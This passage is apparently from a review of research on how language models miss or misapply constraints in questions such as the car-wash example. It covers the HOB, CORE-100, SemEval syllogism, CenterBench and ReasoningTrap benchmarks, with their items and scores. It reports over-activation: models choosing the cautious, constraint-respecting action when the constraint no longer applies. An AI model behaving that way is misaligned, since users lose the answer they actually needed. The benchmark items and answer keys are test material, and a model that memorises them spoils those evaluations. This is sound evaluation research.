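To find out whether the models knew better, Wu and colleagues took the requests with which four of them had complied despite noticing the problem, and asked again in three ways. The hint warned that the task might be impossible and told the model to judge this first. The reveal announced that the request was a trap, and told the model to find the impossible premise and not to attempt the task. In the isolated question, the model saw only a one-sentence statement of the problem and had to say whether it was realistic. The table gives the share of these cases that became strict passes:

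| Model | Hint | Reveal | Isolated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the misleading framing suppresses knowledge that the models have. This conclusion is almost guaranteed for the cases they asked about again, since the models had already pointed out the problem the first time. They did not ask again about the hard fails, where the models never mentioned the problem, so it is still unclear what the models know in those cases. Hard fails made up between 29% and 60% of the four models' responses.

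The high rates are also partly due to the wording. A model that follows the reveal's instructions cannot comply with the request, and the isolated question contains no request. The isolated question also states the fact being tested. If the statement is that a slotted spoon cannot hold water, the model only has to agree, as in EUREQA's knowledge check. The hint is a fairer test because the model still has to find the problem and decide what to do about it. With the hint, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 60% of its cases. No condition repeated the original request unchanged, so it is also unclear how many responses would have changed by chance.

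### What a correct probe proves

A correct answer to a probe can show that a model ignored what it needed, but only if the fact probed is enough to answer the main question. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, propose a way to check this without running a model. A set of probes passes if at least one action is right in every situation where the probes have the same correct answers. Scientist QA passes because a "yes" for one scientist and a "no" for the other leave only one candidate. The probe "Does a car have to be at the car wash to be washed?" fails because the answer is "yes" even if the car is already there, in which case the user should walk. A second probe about where the car is would solve this.

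They also built 1,200 cases that pass the check by design. Each has a log of events that establishes eight facts, and a list of rules under which four of those facts determine the right action. They tested small, fast models that choose an action without writing out their reasoning. One of these, JEV, chose correctly in 79% of cases when it was given the log and in every case when it was given only the facts. In at least 97% of its errors, it had answered the probes about all four relevant facts correctly. This is strong evidence that a model can have every fact it needs and fail to combine them, although here the facts were in the prompt and not in the model's memory. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, chose correctly in 93% of cases. It had all four facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of them came from misreading the log.

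A probe can also direct the model to a fact it would not have considered. On 2,783 more realistic cases, Li, Krishnan and Padman listed the probe questions in the prompt before asking for a decision. The questions alone raised JEV's accuracy by 1.8 points, and adding JEV's own answers increased the gain to only 2.1 points. The effect is small, but the prompt already contained the information that the questions asked about.

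The cue probably matters more when the constraint is implied. Asking whether the car has to be at the car wash supplies the constraint that the model missed. A "yes" shows that the model can recognise the constraint, but not that it could have identified it without the cue. An open question, such as what someone needs to bring to a car wash, reveals less. This problem is smaller in Scientist QA because the main question already names both candidates and the prize.

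A correct main answer does not prove that the model used the fact either. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning missed at least one probe on 38% of the Scientist QA items that it answered correctly. Each item has only two candidates, so some of those correct answers were probably guesses, and others may have come from an association that happened to favour the right person.

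## Paired tests that remove the constraint

A model that always recommends driving scores perfectly on questions that require bringing the vehicle. To detect such a model, researchers pair each question with a version that removes the constraint, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card.

### Contrast sets

Testing in pairs is older than chat models. The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics, where it means two words, such as "pat" and "bat", that differ in one sound and in meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to existing language tests. Experts took items from a test and made small edits that usually changed the correct answer, giving each item a "contrast set" of close variants. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it answers the original and every variant correctly.

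The researchers edited items from ten datasets in this way and tested a strong model of the time on each. Scores fell on all ten, by 5 to 26 points. For four of the datasets, the researchers also took the test themselves, on items someone else had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 7 points, so the edits had not made the items much harder for people.

One of the ten tests was for a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" belongs to "demanded". The parser was right about 65% of the original sentences and 46% of the edited ones. If its errors on the two had been unrelated, it would have got both right in about 30% of pairs, but it did so in only 17%. This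 suggests that it often chose the same attachment whatever came after "with", so it got one version right and the other wrong.

Gardner and colleagues advise against using a model to choose the edits, as in adversarial filtering. They also note that contrast sets can show that a model has learned the wrong rule but can't confirm that it has learned the right one, because a few edits never cover every way an item could change.

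On questions like the car wash, the consistency score doesn't distinguish a model that always says "drive" from one that always says "walk". Both score zero, although they make opposite mistakes.

### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

In a revised version of their paper, which first appeared in March 2026, Li and colleagues use measures that separate the two mistakes. Let *a* be the share of replies in which the model chooses the action that respects the constraint when the constraint applies, and let *r* be the share in which it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed. For the car wash, *a* is how often the model says "drive" when the car needs washing, and *r* is how often it says "drive" when the user only wants a gift card.

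- Under-activation, or ignoring a constraint that applies, is 1 − *a*.
- Over-activation, or acting on a constraint that does not apply, is *r*.
- Selectivity is *a* − *r*.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two versions, (*a* + 1 − *r*) ÷ 2, which equals (1 + selectivity) ÷ 2.

An ordinary set of hard negatives reports only *a*. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it shows how far this one-sided score misleads:

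*a* − (*a* + 1 − *r*) ÷ 2 = (*a* + *r* − 1) ÷ 2 = (over-activation − under-activation) ÷ 2

The one-sided score is too high when a model over-activates more than it under-activates, and too low in the opposite case. For the model that always says "drive", *a* and *r* are both 1. Its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, so its one-sided score of 1 is 0.5 too high. A model that answers by coin toss also has a selectivity of 0, but its one-sided score of 0.5 matches its balanced accuracy.

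Real models fall in between. In Li and colleagues' main test, GPT-5.4 chose the constraint-respecting action 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it did not. Its selectivity is 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is about 0.81, so the one-sided score of 0.92 overstates its performance by 0.11.

### Varying the distance

The revised paper's first experiment varies the distance to the car wash and measures how strongly seven open-weight models favour walking. Distance should make no difference to a model that uses the constraint properly, because the car has to be at the car wash whether the trip is 10 metres or 10 kilometres. A graph of that model's preference against distance would be a flat line on the "drive" side.

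None of the curves was flat. The models favoured walking at short distances, but this preference weakened and then reversed as the distance grew, much as it did for errands that didn't require the car. The constraint shifted the whole curve towards driving (by 2.0 to 10.1 in log-odds), but the models weighed it against distance when it should have ruled out walking at every distance.

The first version of the paper gives more detailed results for six models at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, with trips to a coffee shop for comparison. At 10 metres, the log-odds for walking to the car wash ranged from 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B to 12.8 for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. Even at the lowest figure, the model gave "walk" about 11 times the probability of "drive". The models began to prefer driving only at distances between about 800 metres and 3 kilometres, where many people would take the car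 anyway.

The comparison trips are essential because a model that always answers "drive" would also produce a flat line for the car wash. Only the coffee-shop curve would show that it answers "drive" there too. It is harder to avoid the reverse problem, in which the constraint shifts a model's curve so far that the model answers "drive" at every distance even though it still weighs the distance. Its answers alone would look the same as those of a model that treats the constraint as decisive.

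Similar sweeps with other questions gave mixed results in the first version. Five of the six models correctly preferred the courthouse to a copy shop for certified documents, however cheap the copies were, and four correctly answered a question about carrying a sofa home. But when the prompt asked about moving a 500-pound safe and varied how much time was at stake, several models leaned towards carrying it by hand.

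These scores come from the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly after the prompt, before the models write any reasoning. They measure a model's immediate preference, which it may overcome if it writes out its reasoning first.

### HOB: which constraints models miss

The second experiment uses the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of about 500 prompts that Li and colleagues wrote by hand. Each prompt pairs a tempting cue with a constraint. The cue is that one option is nearer, faster or cheaper, or simply sounds right for the job. The constraints fall into five families:

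- Presence: an object must be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash.
- Capability: the method cannot do the job, such as carrying a sofa home on foot.
- Validity: a precondition fails, such as driving somewhere when the car has a flat tyre.
- Scope: the service doesn't cover the request, such as a petrol station that doesn't repair tyres.
- Procedural: a step or a time requirement is not met, such as a shop that has already closed.

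On HOB's 142 constraint-active prompts, 14 models averaged 61.5% for presence constraints and between 82% and 93% for the other families. The car-wash question involves a presence constraint, the family with the lowest average, so it is a poor guide to how models handle constraints in general.

The first version reported much lower scores, including 44% for presence, partly because it counted a prompt as correct only if all ten replies were right. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4.6 passed more prompts than DeepSeek R1 (68% against 64%) because its answers varied less, although DeepSeek was right in more of the single replies (83% against 80%).

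One result from the first version fits poorly with theories in which stronger associations cause more errors. Li and colleagues wrote some prompts with weak, medium and strong versions of the cue. For the safe, the weak version says that carrying it by hand would be a bit faster than waiting hours for movers, while the strong version says that it would be "instant" by comparison. Average accuracy was 60% with weak cues, 56% with medium ones and 63% with strong ones, so it did not fall steadily as the cues got stronger. However, the researchers chose the wordings by judgement and did not measure how strongly a model associated each one with the wrong answer. A prompt that blatantly promotes carrying a safe upstairs may also make a model less likely to recommend doing so.

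### CORE-100: the same scenario with and without the constraint

HOB's constraint-active prompts can't show whether a model is selective or just cautious. For that, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, which has 100 scenarios, each in four versions:

- The constraint applies, but the prompt does not state it.
- The constraint applies, and an added sentence states it.
- The constraint applies, and the added sentence is irrelevant.
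- A small change removes the constraint.

Claude drafted and repaired the texts, and 22 trained annotators chose the action they would prefer in each case. The annotators rated 100 scenarios in the first round, 46 in the second and 35 in the third, some of them repaired versions of earlier ones. The researchers kept 54, 28 and 18 of these, respectively. In July 2026, the researchers gave all 400 prompts to ten models, seven times each. The models had to choose one of two actions, so a simple program could extract almost every answer.

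| | Constraint applies (*a*) | Constraint removed (*r*) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
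| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

All ten models over-activated more than they under-activated, so the one-sided score overstated each model's performance by 4 to 11 percentage points. Using selectivity instead changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every constraint-active prompt correctly and ranks first on those prompts alone, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth.

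Some of these differences in rank are too small to rely on. Li and colleagues also recorded each model's most common answer to both versions of a scenario. The answer changed as it should in 84 scenarios for DeepSeek R1, 82 for Gemini, 81 for Claude Opus, 80 for Kimi and 41 for Llama 4 Scout. A slightly different choice of scenarios could easily reorder the first four, but it would not move Llama 4 Scout above any of them.

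The models failed in different ways when removing the constraint did not change their answer. Claude Opus kept to the constraint-respecting action in all 19 such scenarios. GPT-5.4 did so in 29 and kept to the familiar shortcut in eight. Llama 4 Scout was more evenly divided, keeping to the constraint-respecting action in 39 and the shortcut in 19. Chance in sampling explains little of this for Claude Opus, which got 95% of the 400 prompts right in all seven tries and none right in only five or six.

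Breaking the results down by constraint family, averaged over the ten models, shows that the two kinds of error have different patterns:

| Constraint | Scenarios | Constraint applies (*a*) | Constraint removed (*r*) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 16 | 0.729 | 0.188 | 0.540 |
| Capability | 22 | 0.923 | 0.206 | 0.718 |
| Validity | 21 | 0.995 | 0.215 | 0.781 |
| Scope | 24 | 0.996 | 0.214 | 0.782 |
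| Procedural | 17 | 0.997 | 0.280 | 0.717 |

Under-activation occurs almost entirely with presence and capability constraints. GPT-5.4 got 47% of the presence prompts right and every prompt in the other families. Over-activation is spread across all five families. It was slightly lower for presence than for the others, but the difference is well within the margin of error. This pattern supports the result from HOB and rules out the explanation that models do better on the other families only because they are more cautious there.

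The versions with an added sentence test whether a model can use the constraint once the prompt states it. For Llama 4 Scout, a sentence stating the constraint raised accuracy from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant sentence left it at about 81%. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B also improved by about 10 points when the constraint was stated, and got slightly worse with the irrelevant sentence. So a longer prompt or an extra pause before the question cannot explain the gain. The strongest models had little or no room to improve.

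### How far to trust the pairs

The human figure of 0.867 is probably too high, because the same ratings were also used to select the scenarios. Scenarios that divided the raters were less likely to be included, which gave the raters an advantage over the models. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a fair comparison would need new raters. The raters had also seen earlier versions of 40 of the scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of 0.009 over the raters therefore understates how well it did, if anything, although a lead that small means little anyway.

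The raters also found the constraint-removed prompts less natural. On a scale from 1 to 5, these prompts averaged 3.3 to 3.6 across the three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for prompts where the constraint applies. Slightly odd wording may lead a model to treat the question as a trick, which would raise its over-activation. The raters over-activated only 10% of the time on the same prompts, so the wording doesn't make the error unavoidable, but it may have affected the models more.

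The test also makes models choose between two actions, so they cannot give a useful reply such as "walk, unless you also want the car washed". All the prompts are in English, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

Selectivity counts both errors as equally bad, but a user might not. Someone who walks to the car wash has to go back for the car, while someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the gift card. CORE-100 counts driving as an error in the second case only because the human raters preferred walking.

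Suppose that ignoring a constraint (under-activation) is ten times as bad as acting on one that doesn't apply (over-activation). Claude Opus 4.6 then has an average penalty of 10 × 0 + 0.184, or 0.184, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has one of 10 × 0.007 + 0.117, or 0.187. At about this ratio, Claude regains the top position it held in the one-sided ranking, and higher ratios favour it further. The same weights put GPT-5.4 back ahead of Qwen3-32B. The paired scores are still more informative than the one-sided score because users can apply their own weights to them, but they don't determine which model is best for a given purpose.

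### A grader misled by the constraint

Li and colleagues also tested how the information given to a model grader affects its verdicts. They took 480 CORE-100 replies, 120 from each version of the prompts, whose correctness the program had already established. GPT-5.4 graded every reply under two sets of instructions. One set described the scenario's constraint, even for prompts that no longer contained it, while the other was neutral between the versions.

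With the neutral instructions, GPT-5.4's grades matched the program's on all 480 replies. When the instructions included the constraint, its grades still matched on all 360 replies to prompts where the constraint applied, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to constraint-removed prompts as wrong. Presumably it applied the rule that the car must be at the car wash to replies that recommended walking, without checking whether the user wanted a wash, which is the same error the test is meant to detect.

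An error like this could invalidate a paired test. It would have lowered measured accuracy on these 120 constraint-removed replies from 80% to under 1%, making a fairly selective model appear to recommend the constraint-respecting action almost every time, whatever the user wanted.

The grader for HOB, Qwen3-32B, had better information because its instructions for constraint-removed prompts included the fact that the constraint no longer applied. It was still least reliable on those prompts. Two people regraded 300 replies, and their grades matched the grader's on 87% and 75% of the replies to those prompts, compared with at least 89% of the other replies. Over the whole sample, Cohen's κ, which has the same scale as Scott's π, was 0.79, whereas the first version of the paper reported 0.95.

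*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a study of models' internal activations, may have the same weakness. It used an earlier set, CORE100, with Qwen3-32B as the only grader. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 60% of the constraint-removed prompts in CORE100, compared with 82% in the later CORE-100. The two sets differ in other ways too, so the grader may account for only part of the gap.

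### What the revision withdrew

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper drew stronger conclusions, even though its comparisons were weaker. It reported that 12 of 14 models did worse on HOB when the constraint was removed, with an average drop of 18 points across all 14, and attributed this to a bias towards the more cautious option. The pairs were supposed to differ only in the phrase that carried the constraint, but some differed in much more. In the original prompt of the printed example, the user asks whether to carry a 500-pound gun safe upstairs or hire movers. In the paired prompt, the user says only that they need to move a desk lamp upstairs and asks for the quickest way. The paired prompt omits the two options, and according to the answer key either would be acceptable.

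The revision no longer relies on these pairs and uses HOB only for prompts where the constraint applies. The bias still appears in CORE-100, where all ten models did worse without the constraint, by about 16 points on average. The human raters also did 6 points worse, so part of the drop probably comes from the prompts. GPT-OSS-120B had stood out on HOB by doing 14 points better without the constraint, which the first version called consistent with genuine reasoning. On CORE-100 it did 11 points worse without the constraint and ranked eighth of the ten models in selectivity.

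The first version also reported that a small hint raised accuracy by 15 points, from 59% to 75%, and treated this as proof that the models had the necessary knowledge. The published percentages imply that this figure compares 37 prompts containing a hint with about 350 others, instead of the same prompts with and without one. Average accuracy was already 69% on the 142 constraint-active prompts, so much of the difference may come from the other kinds of prompts in the larger group. CORE-100's added sentences are a fairer test, and they show a clear gain only for the weaker models.

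The claims about distance changed too. The first version described the models' preference as approximately independent of the goal and calculated that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence. These ratios come from edits that contradicted the original text, for example by making a short trip long. With neutral replacements, the figures in the same table give ratios from about 1.2 to 19. Replacing the goal with something neutral also made Qwen3-4B much more likely to recommend walking. The first version listed this among the signs that the model barely used the goal, but walking is the right answer once the car no longer needs a wash, so the change suggests that the goal did matter. The revision describes a curve that the constraint shifts without flattening, which fits both sets of numbers better.

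Paired scoring also removed most of the benefit that the first version reported from prompting the model to list what the goal requires.

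## Experiments that hold the structure fixed and change what is plausible

In CORE-100, removing the constraint changes which action is right. Other experiments hold fixed what determines the right answer, such as the form of an argument or the grammar of a sentence, and change how believable that answer is. A model that relied only on this structure would do equally well whether or not the right answer was believable.

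### Belief bias in people and early models

Logic suits this design because an argument's validity depends only on its form. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, even if the premises are actually false. The usual test is the syllogism, in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. "Some fish are penguins. All penguins are birds. So some birds are fish" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "Not all canines are fish. No fish are mammals. So all canines are mammals" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because its premises would still be true if canines were reptiles.

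People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people with five now outdated models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. On syllogisms, both people and models were more accurate when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were unbelievable. Most of the effect came from accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. When nonsense words replaced real categories, people and models leaned only slightly towards answering "valid", so unfamiliar wording alone does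 not explain the result.

The effect depended on the difficulty of the task. For one-step inferences, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy. They also used the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but most people choose the 3 instead of the 7. People do much better when the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Three of the five models also did significantly better with realistic rules. This shows that familiar content helps, but it doesn't test whether misleading content hurts, because a rule about letters and numbers is arbitrary rather than unbelievable.

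### How SemEval scores the content effect

In 2026, content effects were the subject of Task 11 at SemEval, an annual workshop where research teams compete on shared tasks. In the main subtask, systems classify English syllogisms as valid or invalid. The other subtasks add irrelevant premises, 11 more languages, or both. The syllogisms form four groups of similar size: valid and believable, valid and unbelievable, invalid and believable, and invalid and unbelievable.

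The competition's content effect is the average of four gaps in accuracy, in percentage points. Two of them compare believable with unbelievable arguments, once among the valid ones and once among the invalid ones. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments, once among the believable ones and once among the unbelievable ones. Only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. The final score is

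accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 10 therefore scores 95 ÷ (1 + ln 11), or 28. With no content effect it would score 95.

Despite its name, this measure also picks up biases that have nothing to do with belief. Here are three imaginary systems, each with 95% accuracy overall:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect | Score |
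|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours believable conclusions | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 10 | 28 |
| Favours the answer "valid" | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 5 | 34 |
| Has trouble with odd sentences | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 5 | 34 |

Only the first system has a belief bias. A better measure would keep the direction of the gaps by averaging how much believability helps on valid arguments and how much it hurts on invalid ones. This gives 10 for the first system and 0 for the other two.

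Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, used a language model to extract the form of each argument and a logic solver to judge it. On its own, this system had a content effect of 26.3, although believability changed its accuracy by less than four points. Its main problem was that it rejected about half of the valid arguments, believable or not. They also had five combinations of model and prompt vote on each argument, and this vote had a belief bias of only 0.8 points by the directional measure.

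### One error can cost 42 points

The score is also sensitive to small content effects, and the main subtask has only 191 test items. One team made a single error, which gave it a content effect of 1.06 and a score of 57.7. Another made four errors but scored 95.8 with a content effect of only 0.02, so its errors must have been spread evenly over the four groups.

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated how large a content effect to expect by chance. If a system has the same true accuracy *a* in all four groups, and each group has *N* items, the expected content effect is about

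200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ (π*N*))

With 98% accuracy and 48 items per group, the expected effect is 2.3, which lowers the score to about 45. Reducing the expected effect to 0.5 would require about 1,000 items per group. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions to the main subtask had a content effect that differed significantly from an unbiased system's. So the ranking below the perfect scores depends largely on luck, and the competition is weak evidence of how much belief bias the entries had.

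### What the best entries had in common

In the main subtask of SemEval-2026 Task 11, at least nine of the 35 entries scored 100. The entry in 19th place scored 39, with an accuracy of 95.3%. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a score of 27.8 for small models trained on a mix of ordinary language and logical notation. The hardest subtask had both extra languages and irrelevant premises, and its best score was 97.2 and its second-best only 49.5.

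The entries that scored 100 and have published descriptions judged validity by looking up each argument's form, rather than by asking a language model. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in a standard form, such as "All B are A. All C are B. All C are A." A short program then checked whether the form was one of the 24 valid ones, out of 256 possible forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also scored 100 by extracting the form and looking it up. In two other subtasks, however, a system trained on synthetic arguments, described in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), finished first or tied for first.

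A program that receives only letters cannot favour believable conclusions, so these perfect scores show that a model can translate the arguments accurately, not that it would judge them without bias. The words can still cause translation errors. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's system, the solver decided close votes and wrongly overruled the majority 11 times. All 11 arguments were valid, and eight had unbelievable content. One of them began "There are no humans that are not made of glass", and the model extracted "no humans" instead of "all humans".

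Translating an argument into another language can even destroy its form. One valid English argument relied on the premise that all dogs are canines. The French version used *chien* for both words, which turned the premise into "all dogs are dogs" and left the argument with two categories instead of three.

Kartáč and colleagues measured how much the separate program helps a small model. When Qwen3 4B judged 500 arguments itself, it was right 84% of the time and had a content effect of 14.7, well above the about 4 expected by chance. When it only translated the arguments into logical formulas and a theorem prover judged them, accuracy rose to 96% and the content effect fell to 2.3. The 14.7 may include a general preference for one answer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) looks inside models for a more direct explanation of the effect.

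The competition provides little evidence of bias in a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. Judging the arguments by itself, the model was 98.4% accurate, and its content effect of 2.1 was about what chance would produce. Muhamad and colleagues nevertheless attribute some of its errors to believability. Their main example is an argument with the premises that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, and the conclusion that some vehicles are bikes. Gemini accepted this argument, which the answer key marks as invalid.

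But the competition uses Aristotelian logic, which assumes that every category has members, so the second premise alone guarantees that some vehicles are bikes. The answer key lists the argument as invalid because it lacks the structure of a proper syllogism. Kartáč and colleagues found the same problem in an argument about birds and animals, and attributed only four of their system's ten test errors to clear mistakes by the system. They also found ten wrong labels among the first 500 training items. As with other hard negatives, an apparent belief bias may therefore be a fault in the answer key.

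### CenterBench: nested sentences

The same design works for grammar. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, built CenterBench, which has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one to six clauses nested inside each other. Half the sentences are plausible, and each of these has an implausible counterpart with the same grammatical structure. The published examples with two nested clauses include these:

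- "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over."
- "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied."

In the first sentence, the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. In the second, the train pedaled past the airplane, the airplane whistled at the bicycle, and the bicycle taxied. You can guess much of the answer for the first sentence from knowing what vehicles do, but you have to work out the grammar to answer for the second.

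Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have all had several successors. Without extended reasoning, average accuracy was about the same on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two nested clauses. A gap appeared at three clauses and exceeded nine points at six. For Claude, it came almost entirely from the easy questions, which ask what something did or who acted on it:

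| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 17.2 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 34.0 |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 32.9 |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 37.9 |

This is good evidence that Claude relied on plausibility when the grammar became too hard to follow. Its accuracy on the plausible sentences barely fell after the second level, so a test with only those sentences would have missed most of the problem.

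The 26.8-point gap reported in the paper's abstract is Claude's median over 36 combinations of question type and nesting level. Averaging Claude's published accuracies over all levels and difficulties gives a smaller gap of about eight points.

Plausibility made one type of question harder. When asked about the consequence of someone's involvement, the three models averaged 14.8% on plausible sentences and 20.4% on implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models away from the actual chain of events. The answer key may also contribute, because the expected answer is often "none". In "The dog that the mailman startled barked", for example, the key says that the dog's involvement has no consequence. A model that gives a plausible consequence will be marked wrong, and a barking dog has more plausible consequences than a taxiing bicycle.

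On easy questions about sentences with six nested clauses, extended reasoning reduced Claude's gap from 37.9 to 2.7 points. On medium questions, which involve counting the people or things and following one nested relationship, it increased the gap from almost zero to 13 points. Gemini's reasoning sometimes led it to reject the situation the sentence described. When asked who read the mailman his rights, it answered that nobody did so directly, although the sentence's grammar clearly showed that the teacher did.

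Madhusudan and colleagues also conclude that plausibility affects people less consistently than models, but they tested only 24 people, and each human accuracy figure is based on one sentence and 18 answers. People did better on plausible sentences at two levels, worse at one and the same at another, a pattern that could easily be due to chance.

### Strange meanings and rare words

A greater problem is that the paired sentences have the same grammar but use different words. "Pedaled past" and "trumpeted at" are much rarer than "hit" and "saw", and a string such as "pedaled past whistled at taxied" is hard to divide into verbs. The scoring software did not recognise some of the verbs, such as "neigh", until the researchers added them. A model with no preference for plausible answers might therefore still do worse on the implausible sentences, because it processes unusual text less well.

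Madhusudan and colleagues reply that this is intentional, because how often words occur together is a large part of what makes a sentence plausible. That is reasonable for measuring the total effect of familiar language, but it doesn't help distinguish a model that chooses the believable answer from one that gets confused. The results by question type don't distinguish them either. Plausibility made a difference of 27.6 points when the question asked what someone did, but only 1.8 when it asked about a nested relationship, such as "What did the entity that was startled do?" Both explanations would predict a clear gap on the nested questions too.

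*ACCORD* (Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues, 2025) controls for strangeness by making every version of a question strange. One question is where someone leaving the planet ends up first, and the options include "outer space" and "pay debts". The prompt adds invented facts, for example that outer space is part of a watch and that paying debts is part of a forest. In one version, the watch is near the planet and the forest is not, so the facts support the familiar answer, "outer space". The other version swaps the watch and the forest, so the facts support "pay debts".

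The two versions differ only in where the word "not" appears, so if a model does better on the first, rare words can't be the reason. Roewer-Després and colleagues report that the leading models of the time scored below chance as the chains of invented facts grew moderately longer. Like the lowest scores on SimpleBench, this suggests that the models favored familiar answers over supported ones.

Syllogisms can also help separate the effect of strange wording from belief bias, because some of them are invalid. Strange wording should lower accuracy on all arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Belief bias should lower it on the valid ones but raise it on the invalid ones, where rejecting the conclusion is correct. The competition's data could be used to check which happens, but its official score ignores the direction of the accuracy gaps.

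### ReasoningTrap: familiar problems with one condition changed

A changed version of a known puzzle can also evoke the familiar solution, which no longer applies. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, May 2025) presents ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 such items. It contains 84 changed problems from two competition mathematics collections, AIME and MATH500, and 80 puzzles based on ten well-known ones.

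In the original version of one puzzle, each pair of rabbits keeps breeding, and the number of rabbits follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the changed version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number stays the same. One reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, took the infertility to be temporary, and calculated the Fibonacci sequence anyway.

Most models did worse on the puzzles when they wrote out long reasoning. These are the shares of correct answers, with the reasoning model named where it is a separate one:

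| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The size of the drop varied greatly. QwQ-32B did better than the model it was built on, so long reasoning does not always cause this error.

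Jang and colleagues had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response to check whether the model being tested had noticed the changed condition. By this measure, Qwen3-32B with long reasoning noticed the condition in 96% of its attempts but answered only 38% of those correctly. Without long reasoning, it noticed the condition in 84% of attempts and answered 74% of those correctly. This check resembles a knowledge probe, except that the evidence comes from the same response as the answer, so no separate question could have given the model a hint.

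Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the failed reasoning:

- Interpretation overload: the model keeps reinterpreting a simple question and may switch between readings.
- Input distrust: the model assumes that the question contains a typing or translation error.
- Partial instruction attention: the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

They also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and changed problems. Accuracy barely changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the changed one, and then it dropped sharply. A model can therefore spend some of its reasoning on the familiar method and still reach the right answer. In failed attempts by reasoning models, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution tended to grow as the response went on.

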